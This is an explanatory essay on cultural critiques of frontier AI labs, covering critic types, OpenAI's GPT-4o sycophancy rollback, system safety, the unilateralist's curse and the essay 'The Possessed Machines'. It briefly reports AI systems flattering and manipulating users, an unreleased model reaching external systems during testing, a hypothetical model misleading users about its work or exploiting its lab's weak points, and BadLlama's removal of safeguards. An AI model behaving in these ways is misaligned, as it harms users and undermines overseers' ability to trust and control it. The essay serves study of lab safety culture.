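# Cultural critiques of the AGI industry: what they claim, how well they hold up, and whether they can change its course

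## What are cultural critiques of the AGI industry?

Cultural critiques of the AGI industry explain what companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) do through their members' shared beliefs, habits, status rules and states of mind. AGI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. The critics include former employees, sociologists, reporters and specialists in industrial accidents. They disagree about a good deal, including whether AGI is a real danger, but they all study the people building it rather than the models, which are the subject of most AI safety research.

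### The labs and the communities around them

AGI has no agreed definition, and as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, many of the proposed definitions come from the companies trying to build it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison, who dates the charter to April 2018, points out that the vagueness matters because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on knowing when AGI had arrived. Forecasts also depend on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of experts whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Daniela Amodei, the president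 of Anthropic, has speculated that some models already on sale are a kind of AGI.

The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. Cultural critics write mostly about three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices twice a year, also covers Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Fortune (2025) reported that many of the companies graded in an earlier edition were explicitly pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. "The AGI industry" includes both the companies that aim to build AGI and the funders, researchers and commentators closest to them, who account for a good part of the culture in question.

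Technical safety work is research on making AI models behave as intended and on testing whether they do. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list its main forms: training a model towards the behaviour its makers want (alignment), attacking it on purpose to find its failures (red-teaming), putting filters around it, monitoring it after release, and trying to read what goes on inside it (interpretability). Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, working with Serena Oduro, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten academic conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72% of those. About 1% studied people, and since that figure counts any research with human participants, work on the labs' own staff can only be a sliver of it. (The count covers conferences alone, so it misses journals,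 where some of the cultural research appeared.)

Much of the early worry about AI risk came from two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around the web forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and expected-value reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its "longtermist" wing gives great weight to people who may live in the far future, which makes human extinction look like the worst outcome. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the alignment research of the 2010s to LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both wrote of AGI as a threat to human existence. The AI safety community (the researchers, funders and writers who work on severe risks from AI) largely descends from these two communities.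 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people in AI safety built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the field respects rigour, moral scruple and the technical contribution of a lone genius more than building companies or coordinating people.

A separate community, AI ethics, works on discrimination, privacy violations and other harms that AI systems already cause. The border between AI ethics and AI safety is not obvious. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining AI safety simply as preventing harm from AI systems fits poorly with how safety researchers talk about their field.

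People and money connect the safety community to the labs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) opens with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes a job building language models at a tech company, and spends spare time reading safety research on the community's forums. The paper presents this path as close to many real careers. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to EA and longtermist causes through his Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. These connections don't make the typical lab engineer an effective altruist, and some lab employees say EA has little influence where they work.

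### What makes a critique cultural

Suppose a lab releases a model after some of its staff have objected. A technical critic might argue that the model is unsafe because, for example, it deceived its testers or helped with a dangerous request. That argument depends on the test results, whatever the testers' character. An economic critic might argue that the lab had little choice because a rival would have taken its customers. The Future of Life Institute relies on this argument when it warns that competitive pressures "may reward profits over safety", and OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A cultural critic asks why nobody at the meeting where the release went ahead thought it was their place to stop it.

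If everyone at the lab were replaced by equally able people from some other background, little would change on the economic account, because the newcomers would face the same rivals and investors, but a good deal might change on the cultural account. Nobody can run that experiment, but when very few people make a decision, the influence of their individual beliefs is sometimes visible. Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives among AI researchers in San Francisco and calls her work an anthropology of disruption, gave some examples to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund backed the early DeepMind, which had no product or business plan, when other venture capitalists would not. Sun says he did so because he personally believed that AGI ought to be possible. She also cites Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies when the market would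 have rewarded such sales.

Neither case is clear-cut, because investors also make odd bets for profit and a company's principles can help it recruit. Still, no one could have predicted from competition alone which investor would say yes.

The two accounts are also hard to separate. Many lab researchers told Sun that if their company dropped out of the race, the others would carry on. This is a claim about competition, but it is also something people in the labs tell one another, and acting on it keeps the race going whether or not it is true.

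### Four kinds of critic

Insiders and former insiders mostly write essays from memory. The central example is *The Possessed Machines* (2026), an anonymous essay that reads the labs through Dostoevsky's *Demons*, a novel in which earnest people help ruin a provincial town. Its author claims to have spent three years at an unnamed lab and to have left in early 2024. Nobody has verified this, and a reply on LessWrong, *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"*, argues that readers should be sceptical of the essay's purportedly first-hand claims. An insider can witness a decision and notice what nobody brought up. But one person's memory cannot show how common something was, and people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of those who worked there. Named insiders are more useful than anonymous ones because colleagues can publicly confirm or contradict what they say. The engineer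 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, recounts that Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. Hubinger said that people there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade.

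Ethnographers and sociologists usually come from outside the industry, and their disciplines require them to explain how they know what they know. Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that formerly distinct circles had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Most of this material is public, so other scholars could check it. The inside of a lab is harder to reach, so researchers usually rely on interviews. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, with participants including at least seven research scientists then at frontier companies and four who had left. The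 interviewers promised anonymity, so readers learn little more about each participant than a job title and a type of employer. Interviews also capture what people say about their work, which may differ from what they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on conversations with people in the field about its prospects and mistakes, openly lists such limitations, including that everyone the author asked already gave some credence to AI as an existential risk.

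Journalists work to looser rules and often get better access. Sun goes to the parties and conferences, and has interviewed lab researchers off the record for an hour at a time. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades, and most told her they had no idea. A formal survey might never have turned that up, but readers can't check it because she can't say who the researchers were. She also recognizes that insiders joke. She describes the talk in San Francisco of a "permanent underclass", people without a stake in AI who will never again have economic leverage, as in many ways an edgy joke, but she takes it seriously because she has watched people change careers over it. Political critics can work without any access. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that AI companies are deploying extremely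 dangerous technologies without the public's consent. The companies' public actions are enough to support a charge like that, but they are much weaker evidence of what anyone inside the companies privately thinks.

Safety scientists begin with disasters in other industries. Kroll and colleagues review the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and other cases, and find that people in the organisations often knew of the hazard beforehand and did not act on it. They treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its staff and incentives, so they count a culture of permanent rush as a hazard, like a weak seal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term to AI developers. The term describes how people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The great strength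 of this tradition is its records, since major accidents lead to inquiries, which can bring out memos and testimony that no ethnographer would ever see. But the records are about shuttles and aircraft, and they cover the cases that ended badly, because organisations that cut the same corners without an accident rarely face an inquiry.

The categories overlap. *Unsafe at any AUC* has four authors, one of whom works at Google Research, which makes him an insider of a sort. The critics also disagree with each other. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and think that talk of hypothetical future systems draws attention away from real ones, whereas *The Possessed Machines* is written as if the catastrophe were on its way.

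### Is there too little of it?

On 25 January 2026, L Rudolf L (2026) posted a summary of the essay on LessWrong, titled *The Possessed Machines (summary)*. L Rudolf L did not agree with everything in the essay, but called cultural critiques of the "AGI uniparty" "vastly undersupplied and incredibly important in modeling & fixing the current trajectory". The essay uses "AGI uniparty" to mean a single culture that supposedly spans the competing labs. In a later comment, L Rudolf L could not remember seeing a substantive cultural, psychological or social critique of the uniparty before.

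Read broadly, that claim overlooks existing critiques. The computer scientists Joseph Weizenbaum, in 1976, and Philip Agre, in 1997, criticized the culture of AI research from within the field. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues belongs to a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, which *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) covered that May. Introducing the issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argued that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in their own mainstream publications. Timnit Gebru and Torres also published their account of the ideologies behind AGI in 2024, and Karen Hao published *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI, in 2025.

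The claim holds up better if read narrowly. Ahmed and colleagues wrote about the AI safety community, which overlaps with the labs but leaves out many of the engineers who build the models, and their four sites did not include the inside of a lab. Critiques of the psychology of lab staff across companies, written by a former employee, do seem to have been rare before 2026. If *The Possessed Machines* was written by someone who never worked at a lab, they are even rarer, because it would not count as one.

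The shortage may partly have been a lack of readers. Someone posted the paper by Ahmed and colleagues to LessWrong, thinking people there would find it interesting, but the commenters discussed how hard the introduction was to read and whether someone should tidy up the formatting of abstracts.

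## What do they add to technical safety work?

Cultural critiques address what people do with the results of technical safety work. They can't show that a model is dangerous, because that requires testing it. Suppose that two weeks before a launch, a researcher at a frontier lab finds that the new model sometimes misleads users about what it has done. The researcher has to judge whether the finding is solid enough to report, and to whom. Colleagues who read the report have to judge whether it shows a real tendency of the model or a quirk of an artificial test. Then someone with authority over the launch weighs the finding against the date, and the lab fixes the model, waits, or releases it anyway. What happens to the finding depends on what people at the lab think is worth mentioning, whom they trust, and how harmful they think a delay would be.

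### A test result on its way through a lab

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly full account of a real case, an update to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o. The updated model, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions, checked the model for dangerous uses and tried it out on a small number of real users. The automated test results generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Experienced staff also spent a good deal of time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody flagged sycophancy by name, and some testers were more worried about the model's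 tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. So even finding the problem depended partly on people, who had decided which tests to build.

OpenAI then relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

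OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest miss was that the company trusted automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. But OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had vague misgivings about updates that turned out fine, and without that number it is hard to judge how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

OpenAI's launch rules also mattered. Only some test results could block a launch, mainly those on direct harm by malicious users, while the company used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress. Even a clear sycophancy score might therefore not have blocked the launch. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, including when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. Kroll and colleagues think this kind of advance commitment matters a great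 deal. Being free to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, so that employees don't have to win the argument again each time.

One possible reason OpenAI went with the numbers is the field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to one score. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Many of the technically minded interviewees were unhappy with the reliance on one score, and one complained of an "obsession with a single metric". But about 71% of the respondents worked in academia, so the survey is only suggestive about how a company decides to launch a product. The reason could also be commercial, since the trial users liked the update and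 OpenAI's business depends on its users. The company's account is consistent with both explanations.

Worrying results sometimes lead a lab to pause work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model internally saw failures that earlier tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into external systems during internal testing. Critics who say the labs ignore their test results have to explain these cases.

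### Safety as a property of the whole system

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of scores known as reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that in combination they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (People's thumbs can favour agreeable answers.)

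Safety engineers know this pattern from older technologies. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a handbook chapter in honour of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, assumes that design choices about a model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. A hazard analysis also has to cover where people use the system, whom it affects, and the formal and informal institutions around it.

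Kroll and colleagues describe safety as an "emergent" property, meaning one that is easy to describe for a whole system but awkward or impossible to describe for its parts. A benchmark score for bias or alignment describes a part. They consider good scores necessary, but accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. In one of their examples, American health care providers used a model to pick out patients who needed extra care. The model treated the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. It could have scored perfectly on a test of predicting costs and still made this error.

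On this view, people and their habits are also parts of the system. Suppose a lab trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, puts a filter in front of it and has a team monitor for misuse. Each safeguard passes its own test. Then the training team, under pressure to make the model less restrictive, relaxes the refusals because it expects the filter to catch anything serious. The filter team loosens the filter because it expects the monitoring team to do the same. The monitoring team sees very little misuse for months and loses half its staff to another project. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal that the three teams have come to rely on one another, but someone who spent a month in their meetings might notice.

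This is probably the cultural critics' strongest argument, and it lets a safety engineer treat culture as a hazard without any theory about the psychology of AI researchers. But the claim can become too broad to use. If the system includes everyone and everything around a model, nobody can test it, and an engineer with limited time will reasonably go back to testing the model. People who worry about AGI could add that a capable, deceptive model might look for weak points in the organisation around it, which a faulty seal can't do. The model's properties would then matter far more than the comparison with aircraft and reactors suggests, although the organisation's weak points would still be there for it to find.

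### Critch's argument

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2024) argued that technical safety research doesn't necessarily do good wherever it ends up. Many researchers, he wrote, would like to find a field that is certain to help humanity, so that they needn't think about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but he thinks no such field exists.

Critch's main example is obedience. Much alignment research aims to make an AI system do what its user intends. AI companies use that ability almost at once, because a model that does what people want is a better product for customers and helps the company's own programmers work faster. An obedient model can also help its users build an unsafe AGI, for instance by writing the code. Critch notes that people once considered this science fiction, but it is now standard practice. He concludes that safety advances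 almost always bring AGI closer and sometimes make humanity less safe.

He doesn't conclude that researchers should stop. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with what was coming. He also allows that an earlier AGI could be safer in some situations, because a later one might be able to suddenly exploit a great surplus of computing power. He asks technical staff for an explicit "social model", an account of who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. He admits he has no simple method for making one.

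Some replies to *Safety isn't safety without a social model* dispute how much follows from its argument. One commenter granted that an obedient AI could still destroy the world, but thought work on obedience was helpful in expectation. If the greatest danger is an AI whose goals nobody managed to specify properly, better methods of control reduce that danger almost regardless of who manages the AI, perhaps even if they also speed up AI development. The commenter accused Critch of presenting the consequences of his own beliefs about AI as though they corrected a logical error. That description of the disagreement seems right to me, because the two sides differ over the relative size of two dangers.

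People who mainly fear an AI that nobody can control will welcome almost any method of control, but those who mainly fear what companies and governments will do with obedient AI will want to know who gets the method first.

The best reply to Critch, and to cultural critics generally, is that a careful culture needs technical methods to act on its concerns. The GPT-4o testers were careful, but they had only a feeling that something was wrong, while the test results were favourable. A test for sycophancy would have given them measurable evidence for their concern. OpenAI needed only caution to pause access to its long-running model in 2026. To restore even limited access, it built new tests from the failures its staff had seen, improved the model's alignment over long tasks and began to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions. A conscientious lab that could do none of this would have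 had to either abandon the model or restore access and hope it behaved safely.

Technical work can also change a culture. Another commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* made an exception for research such as BadLlama, which showed that people could strip the safeguards from one of Meta's models, and reported citing it at least once a week. It is harder to engineer a culture that changes technical work. Kroll and colleagues, who do not dismiss technical work, warn against treating culture as an operating system that managers can install. A lab can quickly copy another industry's checklists, but its staff will still notice whether people who delay launches get promoted.

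### Why a few people's beliefs count for so much

All this would apply to any hazardous industry, but the small number of people who can build frontier AI is a reason to examine their beliefs especially closely. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours that so few people have the technical ability to build these systems that their personal beliefs and preferences become "load-bearing" for decisions that may affect a whole civilisation.

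One eccentric baker hardly changes the price of bread, because there are thousands of other bakers and most of their eccentricities cancel out. If each person's judgement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 judgements is typically off by about 0.01, and the average of five by about 0.45. Rare opinions also matter more in a small group. Sun has heard influential people in AI say that they would be content, or would even prefer, for AIs to run society in place of humans. She doesn't think this view is common in the labs. It could be safely ignored in an industry of thousands of firms, but in AI, someone who holds it might be choosing what a frontier model learns.

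Sun thinks culture matters mainly because it influences which careers people choose. Talent is extremely scarce, judging by the salaries companies will pay, so it matters a lot whether a few dozen gifted young people work on safety or on making models more capable. She says some enthusiasts for rapid progress have turned "doomer" into something close to a slur for people who want to slow down or regulate AI, and that this steers impressionable newcomers away from careful work.

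The argument shows only that beliefs could matter a lot. A chief executive with a close rival and impatient investors may be less free to act on a private belief than the baker. The number of people whose beliefs matter is also uncertain, because many more people can help train a frontier model than can decide to release one.

### A shared bias in a formal model

When any lab can release a dangerous technology by itself, the most optimistic lab's judgement matters more than the average judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) works out the consequences. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one person who thought they would do little harm.

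In their model, *N* agents each consider an action whose true value to everyone is *V*. All want what is best for everyone, but none knows *V*. Each makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, the chance that a given agent acts by mistake is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

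Suppose the agents are labs deciding whether to release a model whose true value is −1, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab releases the model only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent labs, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. The example assumes that no lab is greedy or reckless and that the labs' estimates are correct on average.

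In the model, a shared culture can affect the errors in the labs' estimates. Suppose the labs' staff read the same books, go to the same parties and end up with the same excessive hopes, which add 1 to every estimate. Each lab's estimate is then as likely to be positive as negative, so a single lab goes ahead 50% of the time and at least one of five does so 97% of the time. A shared culture could also make the labs' random errors more alike. If the errors are identical, all five labs make the same decision, and the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to that of a single lab. If the errors are half shared (a correlation of 0.5), the chance lies in between.

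| Chance that at least one lab releases the model | No shared optimism | Shared optimism of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | 16% | 50% |
| Five labs, independent errors | 58% | 97% |
| Five labs, errors half shared | 41% | 83% |
| Five labs, identical errors | 16% | 50% |

A uniform culture thus replaces independent mistakes with shared ones. On these numbers, five labs with identical errors and a shared optimism of 1 are slightly less likely to release the model than five independent labs with no bias (50% versus 58%). The uniform labs are more dangerous only when their shared optimism exceeds about 1.2. So a critic who complains that everyone in the AGI industry thinks alike also has to show that they are wrong in the same direction, and by how much.

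Shared mistakes are harder to correct, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position could hold a majority vote and abide by it. Among five independent, unbiased labs, a vote would cut the chance of release from 58% to 3%. If the labs share an optimism of 1, the chance is still 50% with a vote, because the majority can overrule a lab whose estimate happens to be too high but can't correct a bias that all of them share. Bostrom and colleagues note that voting reduces bias only when the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

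It also raises a problem about who gets to vote. Some people lack the means to take an action only because they once judged it a bad idea. People who thought nobody should build AGI mostly didn't found companies to build it, so a vote among the labs would leave them out. The labs would still share some optimism even if their staff never met.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the model, arguing that acting without general consent is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may look that way, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his peers with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A norm of deferring to the group that restrains a reckless founder could just as easily silence a whistleblower at a lab.

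The model's numbers for the AGI labs' optimism are invented, and whether the labs share a culture is an empirical question. The model also assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, which many people in the labs would deny. If a lab's leaders believe that AGI would be disastrous in a rival's hands but beneficial in their own, they may agree with every other lab about the danger and still build it.

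## What does "The Possessed Machines" say is wrong with the people building AGI?

The anonymous essay *The Possessed Machines*, which runs to about 17,000 words, argues that many of the people making the key decisions about AGI have something morally wrong with them. According to the essay, they can follow an argument about human extinction, often brilliantly, but it doesn't move them. In the unilateralist's model, by contrast, the labs all want what is best for everyone and go wrong only by misjudging what that is. The essay takes most of its vocabulary for describing these decision-makers from Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, in which clever people lose touch with what they are doing in several different ways. Its author claims to have worked at a lab, but this is unverified.

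### The novel

Dostoevsky published *Demons* in instalments in 1871 and 1872. He based it partly on the 1869 murder of Ivan Ivanov, a student in Moscow, by the agitator Sergey Nechayev and his followers, who had been Ivanov's comrades. In the novel, Pyotr Verkhovensky arrives in a provincial town and persuades a handful of local malcontents that they are one cell of a vast revolutionary network. He charms the governor's wife, helps turn her charity gala into a scandal, and gets his cell to murder Ivan Shatov, a former member who has turned to Russian Orthodoxy. Verkhovensky expects the shared guilt to bind the others together. Kirillov, an engineer who has already decided to kill himself, agrees to leave a note taking the blame for the group's crimes. Nikolai Stavrogin, a rich and handsome aristocrat, fascinates nearly everyone, and Verkhovensky wants him as the figurehead of his revolution.

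The essay's title comes from *The Possessed*, the name of Dostoevsky's novel in some English editions. On a common reading, the demons are Western ideas, such as socialism and atheism, that had taken hold of people in Russia. "The Possessed Machines" instead says the characters "are possessed by their own cleverness", by the thrill of reasoning without limit. This reading suits an industry whose members don't all share a doctrine, but it departs somewhat from Dostoevsky, who thought the doctrines mattered a great deal.

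### Stavrogin, Kirillov and Verkhovensky

In a chapter that Dostoevsky couldn't get past the censors, Stavrogin hands a monk a written confession that he raped a girl of about eleven and drove her to suicide (Dostoevsky, 1922). "The Possessed Machines" presents Stavrogin as someone who can analyse a moral question completely and stay unmoved by the answer. It says that people of this type in AI can think about human extinction "as calmly as they contemplate next quarter's revenue projections". It also argues that the confession fails because Stavrogin has made it a performance, in which he wants to be seen facing his crimes without flinching. It sees similar behaviour in "the rationalist-adjacent world", where people compete to be the most willing to discuss torture, genocide and the collapse of civilisation.

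Stavrogin is more ambiguous in the novel. He writes in his confession that he neither knows nor feels good and evil, whereas the essay's Stavrogin knows the difference. Later in the novel, he learns of a plot to murder his wife and does nothing to prevent it, and after her death he writes that in his own conscience he is guilty. That episode is closer to what "The Possessed Machines" alleges about the labs, because Stavrogin sees the harm coming, could object, and lets it happen. But it also suggests that he feels something, though not enough to make him act. A researcher who feels nothing would look much the same to colleagues as one who feels dread and goes to work anyway.

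Kirillov believes that if God does not exist, his own will is supreme and he is obliged to prove it. He thinks the fullest proof would be to kill himself for no other reason, and that this would also free mankind from the fear of death. He is otherwise a gentle man, who offers his samovar to a neighbour whose wife is in labour. "The Possessed Machines" takes an interest in his mistake because it reverses the one Yudkowsky warned against, which is to write down a conclusion first and find the arguments afterwards. Kirillov accepts whatever conclusion an argument leads him to, without checking whether it makes sense.

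"The Possessed Machines" compares him to people in AI who accept calculations like Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize justifies almost any gamble. Suppose AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a future with 10^20 happy lives, and otherwise kills all 8 billion people now alive. The expected gain from building it is 10^14 lives, far more than the 8 billion at risk, so someone who trusts the calculation will build it.

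The same numbers also support the usual longtermist case for caution. About 60 million people die every year, so waiting a decade might mean losing 600 million lives that AGI could have saved. If waiting raised the chance of success by one percentage point, it would gain 10^18 lives. The arithmetic therefore favours building AGI over never building it, but it also favours building it later if that would be safer. One lab employee, discussing the essay on LessWrong, wrote that even a guaranteed paradise lasting a million years for everyone alive wouldn't justify increasing the risks by 10%, and another commenter asked whether a hundred million years would.

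An admirer of the essay suggested that Kirillov better matches the successionists, who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Some of them see humanity's exit as a moral gift to future AIs. That would extend Kirillov's sacrifice of himself to the whole species, most of whom haven't agreed to it.

But a common-sense test is biased against unfamiliar conclusions. In 2010, most people would have found it absurd that a computer program might kill everyone. The early rationalists took the idea seriously because they kept following the argument after it had stopped sounding sensible, and a rule strict enough to stop Kirillov could easily have stopped them from doing so.

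Pyotr Verkhovensky talks like a revolutionary but believes in nothing except his own power and what the essay's author calls "the excitement of watching things burn". While a comrade tries to present his life's work to the group, Verkhovensky pours himself a brandy, asks for scissors and cuts his fingernails. His equivalent in a lab would talk about benefiting humanity because such talk attracts staff, money and trust. The author thinks some of the most powerful people in AI are Verkhovenskys or Stavrogins. Even *Problems with "The Possessed Machines"*, which criticizes much else in the essay, expresses "no qualms" about that claim.

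This is the hardest charge to check. Readers of *Demons* can be sure that Verkhovensky is a fraud because they hear him privately admit to Stavrogin that his cause is really about seizing power. Outsiders rarely hear what a chief executive says in private, and a cynical executive could sign the same charter as a sincere one.

Verkhovensky's father, Stepan, is a liberal idealist of the 1840s who lives off a rich landowner, and Dostoevsky held men like him partly responsible for the nihilists of the next generation. "The Possessed Machines" describes a similar descent in AI, from academic work on fairness, accountability and transparency to the "serious people" who have moved past it. The same admirer pointed out that this gets the history wrong, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worrying about AGI before that branch of AI ethics took shape. The comparison fits effective altruism better, and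 the essay does argue that the movement's altruism can turn into nihilism or a hunger for power.

"The Possessed Machines" also sorts believers into four kinds: genuine, performative, nihilist and exhausted. Among the characters, Verkhovensky is plainly the nihilist, and Stavrogin, who stages a confession, fits the performative kind well. The exhausted kind is useful because people can tire of a belief they sincerely held. But all four might give an interviewer the same answer about the dangers of AI. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to watch what each does when acting on the belief requires a sacrifice.

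### Shigalyov and the pivotal act

Shigalyov is the theorist of Verkhovensky's group. At one of its meetings he presents a system for organising society after the revolution and admits: "Starting from unlimited freedom, I arrive at unlimited despotism." One-tenth of mankind will have absolute liberty and rule the other nine-tenths as an obedient herd. He insists that no other solution exists. "The Possessed Machines" uses his name for any argument that people can't refute once they have accepted its premises. One of those premises is wrong, but people can't find it under the mass of reasoning.

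The author's main example from AI safety is the pivotal act, an action by a powerful AI system that permanently prevents certain catastrophes. Usually people imagine a developer using an AI that it can control to stop all other AI development. The reasoning, as the author reconstructs it, runs roughly like this:

1. An AI with the wrong goals would destroy humanity.
2. The more independent AI projects there are, the likelier such an AI becomes.
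3. So preventing independent AI development makes extinction less likely.

"The Possessed Machines" accepts that this argument is internally consistent but calls its conclusion "monstrous". Nobody could leave, or check the power of whoever controlled the one remaining project. It would be Shigalyov's system, in which one-tenth of humanity rules the other nine-tenths, except that the excuse would be preventing extinction instead of creating paradise.

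*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* objects that this doesn't yet amount to an argument. A chain of reasoning can start from a wish to protect people, end in despotism, and still be correct. The essay's own account of Shigalyov implies that the mistake must be in a hidden premise, so an opponent of pivotal acts should find that premise and argue against it. The objector admits not knowing what it is, but the essay doesn't identify it either.

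A commenter disagreed, arguing that people can know a proof that 1 = 0 is faulty without finding the faulty step. One such proof starts with two equal numbers, *a* = *b*. Multiplying both sides by *a* and subtracting *b*² gives (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*), and cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*. If both numbers are 1, then 2 = 1, and so 1 = 0. It can take a while to notice that cancelling (*a* − *b*) means dividing by zero, but any reader can reject the proof immediately. The commenter thinks an intolerable conclusion also shows that something earlier has gone wrong, though the contradiction is moral rather than logical.

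Probability theory supports part of this. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as likely as all of its premises taken together. If someone thinks that each of four premises is 90% likely, then the chance that all four are true is at least 60%, so the conclusion must be at least 60% likely too. Someone who holds those opinions and is also 95% sure that the conclusion is false has contradicted themselves and must change at least one opinion, but probability theory doesn't determine which. When the conclusion is that 1 = 0, the choice is easy, because no one trusts a clever proof more than basic arithmetic. Moral revulsion is a less reliable guide, since many people once thought it monstrous to dissect the dead.

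The third line of the argument is a factual claim, and the fact that it is horrible is no evidence against it. A worldwide monopoly on AI might well make extinction less likely. People are revolted by the further claim that somebody ought to establish one, which needs several more premises. The reduction in risk has to be worth the loss of freedom, and milder measures, such as a treaty, must be unable to achieve most of that reduction. The developer also has to be capable of carrying out the plan and trustworthy enough to hold that much power indefinitely.

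These are at least some of the hidden premises, and the last is easy to doubt. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the agent who acts alone tends to be the one who has most overestimated the value of acting, and a developer weighing a pivotal act is in the same position. The author's complaint about unchecked power is therefore only part of a good argument. The author also needed to give a reason to think that the power would be misused or that a less drastic plan could work, but used the word "monstrous" instead.

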